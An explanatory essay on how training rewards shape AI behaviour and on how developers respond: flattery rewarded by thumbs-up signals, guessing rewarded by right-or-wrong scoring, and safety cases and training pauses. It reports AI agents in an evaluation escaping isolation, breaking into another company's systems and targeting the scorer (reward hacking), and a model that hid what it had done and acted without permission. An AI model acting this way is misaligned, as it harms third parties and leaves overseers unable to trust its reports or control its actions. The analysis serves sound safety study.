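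A small change in weights can change which reply training favours. Suppose an honest reply scores 5 on the main signal and 2 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 4 and 5. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.2, the honest reply scores higher overall, 5.4 to 5.0. If the weight is 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, 6.0 to 5.8, and training then makes replies like it more common.

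The new model's results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The trial with users wasn't an independent check, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which it had just used as a reward. A model trained to get more approval was likely to pass. The testers were more independent because they compared the model with OpenAI's written description of how it should behave, which discourages flattery. A company can't cancel every release that feels slightly off to someone, but OpenAI could have asked these testers what bothered them and designed a test for it. It has since promised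 to test for flattery before release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't report training the same model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed.

### Guessing when a wrong answer costs nothing

An objective can also encourage bad behaviour even when every individual score is correct. Many benchmarks and reinforcement learning rewards give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a model that says "I don't know" gets the same score as one that answers wrongly.

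Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a 20 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it says it doesn't know the others, it scores 60 and makes no mistakes. If it guesses, it scores 68 on average and gives 32 wrong answers. A developer who chooses between two such models by score will therefore tend to pick the one that makes up answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proves that when wrong answers and admissions of ignorance both score zero, some guess always has a better expected score than admitting ignorance.

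Log loss doesn't have this fault, because it rewards honest probabilities. The fault returns when developers train on right-or-wrong scores. If some answers in a group are correct, GRPO gives "I don't know" the same negative weight as a false answer and gives a lucky guess a positive weight.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA and SWE-bench. Reward models can also give it no credit, since human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

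Changing the scoring rule changes which behaviour earns the most points. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and declining to answer scores 0, a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of −0.6. Guessing is then worthwhile only when the chance is above 50 per cent. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained a model with full marks for both correct answers and admitting uncertainty. The model then declined to answer 55.2 per cent of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions. On those it answered, its accuracy was 40.2 per cent, up from 22.3 per cent before training. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 18 right and 27 wrong, whereas before training it had got most of them wrong.

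That reward is also flawed, because a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would get a perfect score. The trained model still answered nearly three-quarters of the questions on GPQA, so training stopped well short of the maximum reward. Giving less credit for "I don't know" is safer. With a credit of 0.3, a model scores better by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 30 per cent. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate credit can greatly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

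### When a mistake can be undone

OpenAI was able to correct the flattery quickly because people noticed it within days and the company still had the old model. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Rolling back a model doesn't undo what people have already done on its advice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. Some of them may have sent an angry message or left a job because the model encouraged them to. Still, restoring the old version stopped the harm from growing.

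In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and can use tools such as a command line. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

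Many of these agents had tasks that, by mistake, were impossible to complete as intended, and they looked for another way to get a passing score. This behaviour is much closer to adversarial Goodhart than anything Gao and colleagues saw in 2022, when a language model drifted towards overrated answers without investigating the reward model.

The incident occurred during an evaluation and doesn't show which training objective, if any, produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation might include removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR also had to leave much of its analysis of the agents' records to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Its findings are good evidence that capable models sometimes target the scorer instead of doing the task, but much weaker evidence about how they learned to do this.

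OpenAI could stop the agents but couldn't undo the break-in at another company. A plan to release a model and withdraw it if something goes wrong would not have helped, because the harm happened before any release. One of the investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

A developer can therefore rely on trial and error only while she can contain the trial, notice errors and reverse most of their effects. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that came closer to meeting these conditions. The company allowed limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, saw failures that its tests had missed, and paused access. It designed new tests and safeguards based on those failures before restoring limited access. OpenAI took this as support for learning from gradual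 use, and the argument is fair where the mistakes are small, as Heaviside's were.

### Pauses and safety cases

In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites as reasons the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tried smaller ones.

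Another pause followed in September, after an agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report on this pause and on OpenAI's separate decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

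On 28 September, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run that trains a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A safety case usually addresses whether a system is safe enough to deploy (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). OpenAI's proposal moves the argument to the training stage, which makes sense after an incident that happened before deployment.

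Under the guidelines, developers should not reward models for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines also call for keeping records that agents can't alter and tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested. This tracking matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass every test and still be dangerous. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model.

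A safety case of this kind requires evidence that the run won't cause serious harm even if the reward turns out to be wrong. It doesn't require proof that the reward measures what its name suggests, so it demands less than a full justification of the objective, but it can still be very hard to make.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. It had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

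Its competitor Anthropic announced a delay on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that it had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first phase of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft.

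### Whether delay is worth its cost

Delay is easiest to defend when a mistake would be permanent. Suppose two training runs each have a 2 per cent chance of going badly wrong. The developer could reverse the mistake in the first run, at a loss of 10, but not in the second, where the loss would be 1,000. A check that catches half of such mistakes prevents an average loss of 0.1 in the first case and 10 in the second. If the delay causes a loss of 5, it is worthwhile only in the second case, although the two objectives are equally doubtful.

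The calculation depends heavily on the 2 per cent figure, and nobody knows the true one. If it is 0.5 per cent, the check saves only 2.5 on average even in the second case, so the delay isn't worth it. Earlier runs that went well can't establish the figure, because the next run may push a more capable model harder. Supporters of delay can reply that this uncertainty is a reason to wait, provided the developer uses the time to run tests and learn more.

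Delay means that users get useful models later, and some of the lost benefits could be large. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI to bring great improvements in medicine and poverty reduction. Monitoring also takes substantial computing power. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new system uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors. A halt can also delay safety research. OpenAI gave that research priority but still had to move it to more secure systems, along with its other work.

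Competition makes delay harder to accept. Amodei said that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could erase much of a company's lead. If a careful company waits, a careless one may reach dangerous capabilities first. This weakens the case for one company waiting on its own and strengthens the case for rules that apply to everyone. But a company could use the same argument to excuse any risk, since it can nearly always point to a competitor.

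Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a voluntary pause is real. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see it begin, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The critic still believes something changed, because Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing had also disclosed a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

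A company could answer this objection by saying in advance what evidence would end a pause and letting outsiders examine that evidence. The Hugging Face investigation suggests such access is possible. Its three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand records of what individual agents had done, although OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.
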